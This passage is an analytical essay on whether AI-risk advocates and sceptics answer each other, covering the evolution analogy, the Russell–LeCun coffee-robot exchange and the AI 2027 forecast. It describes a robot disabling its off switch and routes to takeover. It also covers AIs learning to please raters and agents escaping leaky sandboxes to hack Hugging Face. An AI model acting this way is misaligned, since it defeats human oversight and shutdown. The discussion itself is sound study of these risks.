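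Other critics accept more of the analogy. In 2022 Paul Christiano suggested that animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers choose what to train for and evolution doesn't. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes a similar comparison in response to the 2025 book. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that the analogy may have been a reasonable guide in 2005, when people had little other evidence, but argues that direct evidence of trained AIs' behavior now outweighs it.

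#### The answers

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* disputes Pope's conclusion that nobody should cite evolution at all. It argues that explaining one episode in human history doesn't make the rest of evolution irrelevant, and that we would lose nearly all arguments from similar cases if we threw out every comparison whose mechanism we understood and which didn't apply directly to AI. This seems right, and Pope probably overreached, but he could give up that conclusion and still be right that evolution is weak evidence.

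The 2025 book uses the analogy again in its fourth chapter, and the supplement develops it in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. Squirrels have an urge to hoard nuts but don't know that this will help them survive the winter. Humans like sugar because sweetness used to be a sign of nutritious food. The page compares AI developers to natural selection because they keep whatever works without knowing how it works.

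Pope's point about values counts against this version, but his point about speed doesn't, because the squirrels have nothing to do with speed. So Yudkowsky and Soares have repeated one of the two arguments.

The authors very likely knew of Pope's objection, because his essay won a first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, which hosts a copy on its website. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* doesn't mention him, but it is one page in a large collection, so the omission is poor evidence that they never answered him.

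The page also contains two passages that limit the damage to its case if Pope is right. One says that any method of growing a superintelligence will probably run into trouble, "including methods that have no direct parallel in biology". The other gives a reason that doesn't involve evolution, so refuting the squirrel example would not refute it. When people rate an AI's answers, an AI that does what helps them fits the training data no better than one that does what makes them *say* it helped. The page says that current AIs are in practice learning the second.

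Barnett and colleagues renewed the criticism two months after the book came out. They say that evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think this makes gradient descent more like human learning, which is fairly predictable. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will nearly always come to condemn it too.

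A commenter on the forum copy answered that gradient descent does reach every connection, but only through a scoring rule and an update rule simple enough to fit into DNA. Developers don't set each connection by hand, and they choose scoring rules largely by seeing what works. So the fine control that Barnett and colleagues describe exists more in principle than in practice.

In an online discussion of the book, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, also answered the breeding objection by comparing trained AIs to tigers. Tigers' prey can't tell orange from green, so nothing selected against bright orange fur. Training might likewise shape the behaviour that developers test, while the rest could turn out strangely. The employee thought that Yudkowsky and Soares might not put it this way, so the reply supports the claim more than it shows that they answer their critics.

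The analogy has therefore been answered and contested, though mostly by people other than its two best-known users, Yudkowsky and Soares. A novice should leave open whether they themselves have answered Pope's point about values until he has searched the rest of the supplement and their comments elsewhere. They could easily have put a link to a reply next to the passage about squirrels, and it would have helped. The lack of a link should lower his trust in them a little, as silence usually does, but much less than a clear case of the marker would.

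### Knowing about human values and caring about them

Matthew Barnett, one of the three Mechanize authors, had made a more careful version of the third complaint, about reinterpreting old claims, two years earlier. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) claimed that language models were better at judging right and wrong than MIRI's old arguments had implied.

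Barnett separates two problems. The first is to specify human values, which means producing something that can rate how good or bad an outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person could. The second is to make an AI care about those values. Barnett says MIRI's staff used to present both as hard. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. He took this as evidence that the first problem was easier than MIRI's staff had thought, and said they should admit it.

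He also said, at the top of the post and again further down, that he was *not* accusing MIRI of having thought that AIs wouldn't understand human values.

The older texts, as Barnett and the people who answered him quote them, include these:

- **2007:** In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, you wish for your mother to get far away from the centre of a burning building, and the wish throws her out of it. "You failed to ask for what you really wanted," he explains.
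- **2016:** A paper by Soares says: "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." Its abstract says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended".
- **2017:** In a talk, Soares uses the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. The first difficulty, he says, is that Mickey's instructions "left out a bunch of other terms Mickey cares about".
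- **2017:** MIRI's technical agenda says that a system smart enough to work out the intended goals "must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them".
- **About 2017:** A page on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky wrote for, imagines a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns our true values. Having it, the page says, "probably solves the whole problem".

The burning building, the cauldron and the Arbital page are mainly about specifying values. The 2016 abstract and the 2017 agenda are about caring.

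#### MIRI's replies

Three of the people Barnett had named replied under his post. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never since 1996 thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what humans would approve of. He said the problem was always to get the right values into the AI's preferences, and "getting it into the AI's predictive model is not sufficient". On this view, the complexity of human values makes that problem harder even if the AI understands them perfectly, because a lot has to go into its preferences exactly right.

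Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had refuted a claim Barnett never made. He argued that an AI that merely understands our values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 would tell you which outcomes are good. A programmer could therefore, in principle, use its answers as the specification that MIRI had found so hard to write.

Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate another commenter's summary of his position, which was that you can now give an AI a very short instruction to ask GPT what's good. Someone replied that you could also tell it to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. That instruction is just as short, and nobody thinks it makes AI safe. The reply is a good one because the person making it accepted that the specification exists and questioned its usefulness.

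Soares at first thought Barnett had misunderstood his past arguments. After Barnett repeated his disclaimer, Soares apologized for making him do so, but said he could still only half see the point. He also said that if a next-generation model were trained only on text from before 1990 and asked what a superintelligence should do, he didn't expect it to come up with the indirect schemes that alignment researchers later proposed. He admitted that this would only loosely test their disagreement. Rob Bensinger, the third, went through Barnett's quotations and gave others in which MIRI had said the opposite.

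#### Did the claim change?

The 2016 abstract and the 2017 agenda both distinguish understanding a goal from pursuing it, years before GPT-4 existed. It is therefore wrong to say that MIRI thought of this distinction only after chatbots behaved politely, and Barnett doesn't claim that.

Barnett has a better case on specification. A respondent from MIRI told him that they had never considered a usable statement of human values an important part of the problem. That is hard to reconcile with the cauldron example or with Soares's remark about extracting preferences. Barnett replied by quoting the Arbital page.

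The Arbital page may describe something more demanding, however. Its standard is our true values "in all its glory", in a form safe for a superintelligence to pursue without limit, while GPT-4's judgment was roughly that of an average person. Barnett recognized the difference but thought a standard above human judgment was unreasonable. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had said elsewhere that he wasn't asking for perfect alignment, only for an AI that wouldn't kill everyone. The two sides didn't settle this.

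Both sides made concessions. Barnett quotes Bensinger as saying that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would get so good at language so early, and that this had changed some of their views. The surprise must have been considerable, because in 2010 Yudkowsky had answered "Well said" to a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. A year after making his argument, Barnett stood by it but wrote that he had been "too careless" with his language, and that people had misread him in a way he could have foreseen.

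MIRI's side conceded the point about language ability. They also answered the charge that they had once thought AIs wouldn't understand us, and the old texts support their answer. They have replied on whether they used to treat specification as a major obstacle, and on whether its getting easier makes AI much safer, but both questions are still disputed. Nobody in this dispute shows the marker of dialogic irrationality, since everyone replied to the objection they thought they had received, and most corrected their reading when told it was wrong.

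The 2025 supplement repeats the answer given in 2023, with newer examples. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* says that even if an AI had an excellent concept of goodness, nobody would know how to make it reliably pursue that concept. The claim is old, but the supplement repeats the reply to critics along with it, and the case of ChatGPT and delusions gives that reply some support it lacked before.

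*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is less careful than Barnett's earlier post. It says that Yudkowsky and Soares have consistently claimed that their theories fitted the new evidence, but it quotes none of the older texts that would let a reader check this. It also does not mention that both men had discussed the matter with one of its authors, or that Soares had distinguished understanding from caring in 2016.

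### Which version should critics answer?

MIRI has a record of replying to critics in detail. In late 2016 the programmer Maciej Cegłowski published a talk that mocked worries about superintelligence, and in January 2017 MIRI responded to his arguments point by point. Yudkowsky has also argued in public with LeCun. But in 2017 MIRI could not have answered objections based on the language models of 2023, so its reply to Cegłowski is more useful for judging the people at MIRI than for settling any current dispute.

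Their defenders complain in turn that critics single out one book. Barnett and colleagues say that no single text represents everyone who worries about AI, and they choose this book as the closest thing to a standard case. A commenter on the forum copy replies that they could have read several texts and answered the best argument in any of them. The commenter also calls alien drives a "red herring". On a more general version of the argument, a superintelligence pursuing any goal that left out part of what people value would be dangerous even if its motives were recognizably human, and a person with that much power might be dangerous too.

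If the commenter is right, showing that blackmail and flattery are human failings does little to help the sceptics in the dispute about evidence.

Another commenter defends the choice of book because it is the latest version, its authors took great care over it, and repairing their argument may produce one they would reject. That seems fair when the charge is against Yudkowsky and Soares, who chose what to tell the public and can be held to it. But it doesn't support a conclusion about everyone who warns of catastrophe, just as a Senate committee's accusations can't be attributed to McIntyre and McKitrick.

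In her review, Collier says she thinks the book is worse than Yudkowsky's old blog posts, and she tells newcomers to read those instead because they at least contain the real argument. She rejects the book's case but is still worried about superintelligence.

Joe Carlsmith holds a similar position. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he argues that an AI with alien motives might still be reliable enough to use. He is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, though he shares their alarm at having to try it. He thanks Soares for "extensive discussion". A novice can't tell from the acknowledgement what Soares said or whether it was any good, but it does show that Soares spent time on a critic who had taken his argument seriously.

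## The charge that sceptics of AI catastrophe repeat answered objections

People who warn of AI catastrophe make much the same accusation against the sceptics. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, told *Vanity Fair* that LeCun "keeps saying" machines would have no reason to preserve themselves, even though people "have explained this to LeCun in very simple terms". If Russell's account is accurate, LeCun comes close to meeting Anderson's definition.

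In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio replies to 13 objections he had heard from people who weren't worried. He says many of these are the intuitions of people who feel certain and "offer no convincing chain of reasoning", rather than arguments. He is accusing them of dismissing the danger, which is a broader complaint than that they repeat refuted claims.

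LeCun is the best sceptic to test this charge on, because he has publicly made the same claim for at least seven years and his critics have answered him by name.

### The coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. "Intelligence per se does not generate the drive for domination," they wrote. LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the long argument that followed.

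A commenter called Elliot Olds raised the main objection. He argued that power and survival are useful for almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. For example, an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being switched off, because it can't trade while off. Olds said he had never seen LeCun address this idea directly.

Russell then gave a version he called "a simple mathematical observation". He imagined a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

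Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and that the human has a probability p of switching it off before it gets there. Its expected scores are:

- if it leaves the human alone, 1 − p
- if it presses the button, 1

Pressing the button is better whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a million. Nobody gave this robot any desire for power or fear of death.

Bengio asked LeCun what he thought of this, and LeCun made five points:

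1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and you can turn it off.
2. People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards.
3. They would also have to be incompetent not to include a way of adding new safeguards later.
4. Even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
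5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power.

LeCun has replied to the objection, and his reply is relevant because Russell's mathematics shows what his imaginary robot would do, but not whether anyone would build one like it. If the designers subtract a penalty c from the robot's score for harming the human, pressing the button scores 1 − c, and the robot will leave the human alone whenever c is greater than p.

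Zador added that killing people is risky because they retaliate, which works like another penalty. He also said that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. A penalty for harming people doesn't stop a robot from blocking its switch, since that hurts nobody and still scores 1. The designers would need another penalty for blocking the switch, and Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such caveats to add them one by one.

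In his first point, LeCun concedes that the robot has a reason to protect itself until the coffee arrives, although nobody programmed it to. After this exchange, he was defending a narrower claim, that dangerous drives can arise by accident in a badly designed machine, but competent people won't build one that is both badly designed and very powerful.

### Would anyone leave out the brakes?

LeCun compared Russell's argument to warning that cars without brakes will kill people. That's true, he said, but "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

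Russell replied that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time, and one of his examples was social media software that maximizes clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell said this supported his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought this was unremarkable, because people correct bad side effects when they appear, as they did when early jetliners lost wings.

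By the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict every effect of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when problems emerge. He still doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine that could threaten humanity and whose objectives nobody could change. Bengio answered that mistakes do more harm as machines and organizations grow more powerful, which may leave little time to react.

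This is a good example of people answering each other, and it makes Russell's remark to *Vanity Fair* look unfair. But each side left some points unanswered.

LeCun claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody created fossil fuel companies to endanger humanity. He also said that these companies foresaw the problem decades ago and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to correct it. In his later comments, LeCun repeats that society can adjust incentives when something goes wrong, but he doesn't discuss a case in which the offender prevents the adjustment.

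Russell's side also left some objections unanswered. LeCun argued that subgoals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. Neither Russell nor Bengio responded to this argument. When LeCun and Zador proposed defensive machines, Russell called the idea terrifying and said the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio noted that this wasn't an explicit response and had to guess at Russell's argument.

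Bengio gave a fuller answer in 2024. He thinks well-behaved AIs might not defeat dangerous ones, because some weapons favour the attacker. A hostile AI could develop a disease in secret and release it all at once, while the defenders were still looking for a cure.

### The argument with Yudkowsky

In spring 2023 LeCun and Yudkowsky argued on Twitter. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook. Their main moves can be sorted by the kinds of response in the migraine example:

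| Speaker | What he said | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Yudkowsky's warnings frighten people and do harm | Appeal to bad consequences |
| Yudkowsky | Facebook has itself contributed to teenage depression | Attack on the person, though he granted that this couldn't justify his own conduct |
| Yudkowsky | Nobody should keep quiet about a falling asteroid because the news is depressing | Relevant reason |
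| LeCun | This is scaremongering about an asteroid | Bare denial |
| LeCun | People have long used laws to control entities smarter than any individual, such as corporations | Relevant reason |
| Yudkowsky | All of Meta's staff together may not beat the mathematician John von Neumann at everything | Undercutting |

Both men mixed reasons with dismissals, and a reader who saw only the first two remarks might conclude that neither had an argument. Yudkowsky's last point directly answers LeCun's comparison. If a corporation is smarter than its employees only in some ways, our success in controlling corporations is weaker evidence that we could control something smarter in every way.

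LeCun had already compared AIs to corporations in 2019. He admitted then that the law "occasionally fails" to keep corporations and governments in line, and Russell followed with the example of the fossil fuel companies. LeCun used the comparison again four years later, even though he knew about the objection, since Russell had addressed it to him by name. This is the closest he comes to dialogic irrationality in these exchanges.

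But the case is ambiguous, because LeCun had said that people fix bad incentives when they notice them, which is at least a partial answer. He also posts so often that he could easily have given a fuller reply elsewhere. The marker would apply if a search of his posts and talks between 2019 and 2023 found nothing about corporations that resist correction. Until someone does that search, a novice should leave the question open and perhaps trust LeCun slightly less on this one comparison.

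### Short versions and long ones

Around the time of the Twitter argument, LeCun also wrote that AIs would have to be specifically designed to take over and that people would obviously design them not to. This repeats the 2019 claim along with his reply to Russell, though in very compressed form.

In some interviews, LeCun leaves the reply out. Futurism quotes him telling the *Financial Times* that "intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate". He argued that Albert Einstein and other scientists would otherwise have been rich and powerful. But Russell's robot has no desire to dominate either, so this doesn't answer him. In The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun also predicts that AIs will become smarter than people and still take their goals from them, but Russell's robot took its goal from people too.

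LeCun resembles the doctor who is cautious with her critics but writes "prevents migraines" on the packet, though less than these quotations suggest. Journalists choose which of his sentences to print, and according to Futurism he also argued for guardrails and objectives that would make AI "safe and controllable".

### LeCun in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks such incidents are entirely preventable.

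LeCun's reason may be correct, but it doesn't count against Russell, because the coffee robot also does exactly what people asked it to do. It is also hard to reconcile with his 2019 case, which depended on designers not being stupid enough to leave out the safeguards. He now says that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

He could fairly answer that he always expected mistakes, and that engineers can fix a leaky sandbox just as they can fix a jetliner's wing. So the incident is evidence against the claim that developers will reliably include working safeguards. It's much weaker evidence about whether they will repair those safeguards in time, which he and Bengio still disagreed about at the end of the 2019 exchange.

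LeCun addressed the question of time in Seoul in October 2026. He said that AI taking over the world was science fiction, according to a Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He argued that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear and rule over people. He also thought that developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft, given proper safety standards. Calling an AI takeover science fiction is a dismissal, but his argument about gradual progress is a relevant reply to Bengio's worry. Whether progress is gradual enough is a first-order question.

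LeCun's other answer is a design he calls objective-driven AI. He appears to have written that such a system must "by construction" pursue the goals people give it and obey its guardrails, in a passage quoted on the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026).

Bengio's list contains an objection to designs of this kind. Nobody can write down everything an AI mustn't do, so developers will give it a goal G and an approximate safety rule S. This is safe if there is an easy way to achieve G that respects every reading of S. Otherwise, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, much as a company's lawyers look for ways to make money within the letter of the law. A very capable AI would probably find loopholes that nobody had thought of. Guaranteeing that the AI obeys S wouldn't prevent this, because the AI can use a loophole while obeying S.

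In 2019 LeCun said that people could keep adding terms to the objective and train the machine as they would a child. That addresses loopholes, provided that people find them early enough. The marker therefore doesn't apply to the claim that machines would seek to dominate only if someone designed them to, because LeCun has answered the objection, although his answer is contested.

A novice who read only the *Fortune* interview might think otherwise. In it, LeCun calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded" and "crazy", says that people in AI safety usually "have an agenda to push", and accuses effective altruists working at AI labs of "paranoia". (Effective altruism is a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into reducing the risks of AI.) None of this bears on whether the danger is real. LeCun also has a motive, since he now runs an AI company. But people who insult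 their critics may still have answered them elsewhere, as LeCun did.

### Talking past each other on stage

In 2023 LeCun and Bengio took opposite sides in a Munk Debate, part of a Canadian series of public debates. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

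*Munk AI debate*, a blog post by a commentator who agrees with Tegmark and Bengio, lists five ways the two sides talked past each other. One concerned what counts as a threat. LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to recognize the risk so that they would solve it. The commentator compares this to how an outsider might say that fire isn't much of a threat to a modern city, while the fire chief thinks about it all day, even though the two could agree on every fact about fires.

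The speakers also argued about when dangerous AI might arrive, although the motion gave no date:

- Tegmark and Bengio thought superhuman AI might be five to 20 years away, partly because of progress in large language models.
- LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in the same period, but by a different route.
- Mitchell expected nothing of the kind in the foreseeable future.

As the commentator says, nobody would refuse to call a giant meteor an existential threat because it wasn't due until 2123.

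The other problems were that speakers relied on the mood their words created, shifted from whether there was a risk to what governments should do, and argued about which problems deserve attention. Mitchell did the last of these in both her opening and closing statements, saying that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. The commentator objects that this assumes the motion is false, because a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within 50 years would deserve attention even if it distracted from other things.

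A viewer would probably have missed most of these shifts, which are subtler than the one in Rogers and Norton's experiment because every speaker stayed on the subject of AI. All four debaters and the moderator drifted into policy, so that kind of drift is no reason to trust one side less than the other. The debate is useful to a novice mainly as a list of objections to look up in the debaters' writing.

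The commentator also thinks Mitchell wants evidence that nobody could have, a mathematical model already checked against data. He says nobody could supply such a model if astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching Earth, but it would be silly to call the danger negligible. This is an opponent's account, so a novice should compare it with Mitchell's own words before counting it against her.

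### Three arguments from the newspapers

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) say that sceptics make their case mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts. They found hardly any academic publications that develop it systematically. One exception is a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. So they reconstructed three popular arguments and tested each one. A novice should take into account that Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

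According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI is doing now, because it attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the discussion of policy, helps companies steer attention towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate about AI that doesn't exist yet. Versions of this argument appear in a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, in remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, and on the philosopher David Thorstad's blog.

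Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks, which is the opposite of what you would expect if the argument were right. They also cite Erich Grunewald's finding that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased.

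This evidence is useful but not decisive, because interest in present harms might have grown faster if nobody had been talking about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there could be some distraction. Bengio also replies that people don't usually ask others to stop discussing climate change for the sake of child labourers, and that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones both want regulation. The distraction argument has therefore been answered, but it is still contested. Even if it were sound, it would only be a reason to talk less about catastrophe and wouldn't show that catastrophe is less likely.

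Mitchell told *El País* in April 2024 that the existential threat takes the focus away from more important things. Bengio published his list later that year, so it would be wrong to accuse her of ignoring it. But he may have answered her on stage in 2023, and a novice who wanted to press the charge would have to check the recording.

The human frailty objection is that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or malice. We already have good reasons to guard against those failings, so on this view there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers.

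Swoboda and colleagues answer that people may have to study takeovers to learn which failings matter. They also argue that disaster doesn't require human failings, because many researchers could each do something harmless and their results could combine into something dangerous without anyone being at fault. A defender could reply that not foreseeing the combination was a failing. But then every technological disaster counts as human failure, and people can't use the claim to decide what to do. Swoboda and colleagues agree, though, that correcting ordinary human failings would remove many serious risks.

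Similar reasoning was still around a year later. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) says he is less worried about AI killing humanity than about some people using it to "oppress, hurt and kill" others. The marker doesn't apply to him, since he is a journalist and may well not have read a philosophy paper about the argument.

**Checkpoints.** The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. LeCun told the BBC, as quoted by Digital Trends, that an advanced AI would run in a data centre "with an off switch", and that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it". Blake Richards and three colleagues made a more careful case in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and computer chips, so it would want to keep them alive. It could do without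 them only in a fully automated economy, they wrote, and people would have many chances to stop before creating one.

Swoboda and colleagues separately assess the chances of preventing a catastrophe before and after a superintelligence arrives. Beforehand, people would have to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous, and then agree not to build it. AI models have gained abilities that nobody predicted, and no leading lab joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for. Swoboda and colleagues think it would be too late to act once a superintelligence existed, because it could copy itself to other computers, make money on financial markets and hack into weapons systems.

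The part about what happens beforehand is convincing. The reply about resources is weaker, because it doesn't quite answer the objection in *Noema*. An AI that had made a fortune would still need people to run the power stations and chip factories. It might persuade them with money, but it would then depend on them, as Richards and his colleagues said. Bengio comes closer to answering the objection when he says that an AI able to control robots for physical work would no longer need people. He accepts that an AI would need people until then, but disputes how far away that is. This argument, too, has been answered and is contested.

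None of this proves the charge against any particular sceptic. Swoboda and colleagues say they aren't attributing the reconstructed arguments to anyone, so a novice can't take one of their objections and accuse Mitchell or Thorstad of ignoring it. Short remarks to reporters also don't show the sceptics at their best. Richards and his colleagues wrote an essay, Thorstad has written a series of posts on the harms of worrying about existential risk, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have also argued the sceptical case at length. A novice who wants to know whether sceptics have answers should start with writers like these.

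### Have the sceptics heard the objection?

LeCun clearly knows the argument about instrumental convergence, because he summarized it accurately before replying to it. Many of his colleagues may not know it, since the research summary *Instrumental Convergence* reports that only 21% of AI experts were familiar with the concept. The figure seems to come from a survey that Severin Field carried out in 2025.

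If the figure is roughly right, much of the repetition may be innocent, because an AI researcher who says that machines have no urge to dominate may never have come across Russell's objection. The figure is also a reason to give the researcher's opinion on this question less weight, even if they are honest, because agreement among experts is good evidence only if they have considered the main arguments.

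The percentage may understate how many experts understand the idea, because an expert can know that a robot can't fetch coffee if it's switched off without knowing the technical name for this. The result also depends on whom the survey counted as an expert and on who chose to answer. It doesn't show whether the argument is correct.

### Who has to prove what?

Some sceptics would say that they don't owe these objections a detailed answer. They would argue that the burden of proof is on people who predict that a technology will kill everyone, because that is an extraordinary claim about something that has never happened. Mitchell calls the prediction "very unlikely and speculative". The AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes Sarah Myers West, who runs a research institute that studies AI's effects on society, describing much of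 the talk about extinction as "more rhetoric than grounded analysis".

LeCun said in 2019 that until somebody has at least the beginnings of a design for a truly intelligent autonomous machine, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". He used the same phrase in 2023. He has also compared the debate to discussing the safety of airliners in 1890, when nobody knew what an airliner would look like.

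Speculative scenarios are also very hard to refute in detail. If a sceptic explains why an AI couldn't get hold of weapons, someone can suggest that it would hack into them. If the sceptic says that people would switch it off, someone can reply that it would already have copied itself. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly everything, so someone can always suggest another way around the objection, and the sceptic ends up on Govier's staircase. Answering also takes time, which researchers who think that AI is already harming people would rather spend on those harms.

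Bengio turns the burden round. When the possible loss is human extinction, he thinks, people need very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. In a survey from December 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss would be

0.05 × 8,000,000,000 = 400 million lives,

which would justify very expensive precautions.

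Sceptics have compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of heaven or hell is reason enough to believe in God. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction still gives an expected loss of 8,000 lives, and anyone can invent a disaster with those odds. Bengio replies that a 5% chance isn't tiny. That's fair, but the 5% comes from researchers' opinions, and he agrees that such numbers can't settle policy alone.

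The two sides are partly arguing about different burdens of proof. Bengio is arguing about what to do, and it can be reasonable to take precautions against something you think probably won't happen, as people do when they insure their houses. The sceptics are arguing mostly about what to believe, and high stakes don't make a prediction more likely to be true. A novice could accept both arguments by funding research and supporting safety rules without believing that catastrophe is coming.

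The sceptics' defence gives them a good excuse for not answering every scenario, but a weaker one for not replying to a critic who has given a specific reason, as Russell did with the coffee robot. Rolin's rule requires a reply in that case.

It also protects only people who say no more than that the evidence for catastrophe is weak. LeCun goes much further when he says that a takeover can't happen, or would happen only if someone designed an AI for the purpose. Those are predictions about machines that nobody has built, and he has to support them just as Yudkowsky and Soares have to support theirs.

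## Exchanges in which critics were answered and claims revised

A novice who suspects someone of dialogic irrationality needs to know what the opposite looks like. The argument over *AI 2027*, a famous forecast, is a good example. A critic found mistakes in the forecast, the forecasters publicly corrected them, and the critic withdrew a charge of his own that turned out to be wrong.

*AI 2027* is a scenario that a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI could become superintelligent in 2027 and then kill everyone or not, depending on what governments do. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander.

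The title *AI 2027* suggests more confidence in that year than the team had. According to Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal year, the single year he thought most likely. His median, the date by which he put the odds at even, had already moved to 2028. Others on the team had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

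### How the forecast worked

Lifland and his colleagues tried to predict when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two methods used time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

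They started from a horizon of 15 minutes and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. In one version of the future, to which they gave a weight of about 45%, each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then add up to

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

So within 45 months the horizon would double infinitely many times. They called this curve "superexponential". Another part of the model moved the date earlier by assuming that AI would speed up AI research in the meantime.

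### What the critic found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), which was almost as long as the document it criticized. He gave Lifland a chance to check it for factual errors before publishing it.

His most striking objection is that the 45-month total depends on the first doubling time and the 10%, but not on how good AI is at the start. Someone on Reddit had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

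Lifland and Kokotajlo answered this objection in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published that December. They argued that if doublings get easier as AI improves, then a much weaker AI would also need longer for its next doubling. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. The reply addresses the objection, but it also means that the forecast depends very heavily on the doubling time, which they had to estimate from about a dozen data points.

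titotal then ran the model backwards. The forecasters assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.1, and that a superhuman coder would speed it up by about 8.5. Carried back to 2022, their equation gave a factor of about 0.6, as if AI had been slowing researchers down.

This was a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the speedup above 1, but the code interpolated the whole factor. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the two versions give:

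- as published: √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06
- as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The published model therefore had AI research racing ahead much too early. Fixing this alone moved the median date nine months later.

He also noticed that the model hadn't produced a graph on the *AI 2027* website, although Alexander and Kokotajlo had cited new AI results as fitting that graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that they should have used a real output or labelled the curve clearly. They also reported and apologized for another bug, in the code that drew the curve. But they thought titotal overstated the graph's importance, because its curve rose faster in 2025 than a typical run of the model did. Compared with a typical run, the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for their forecast.

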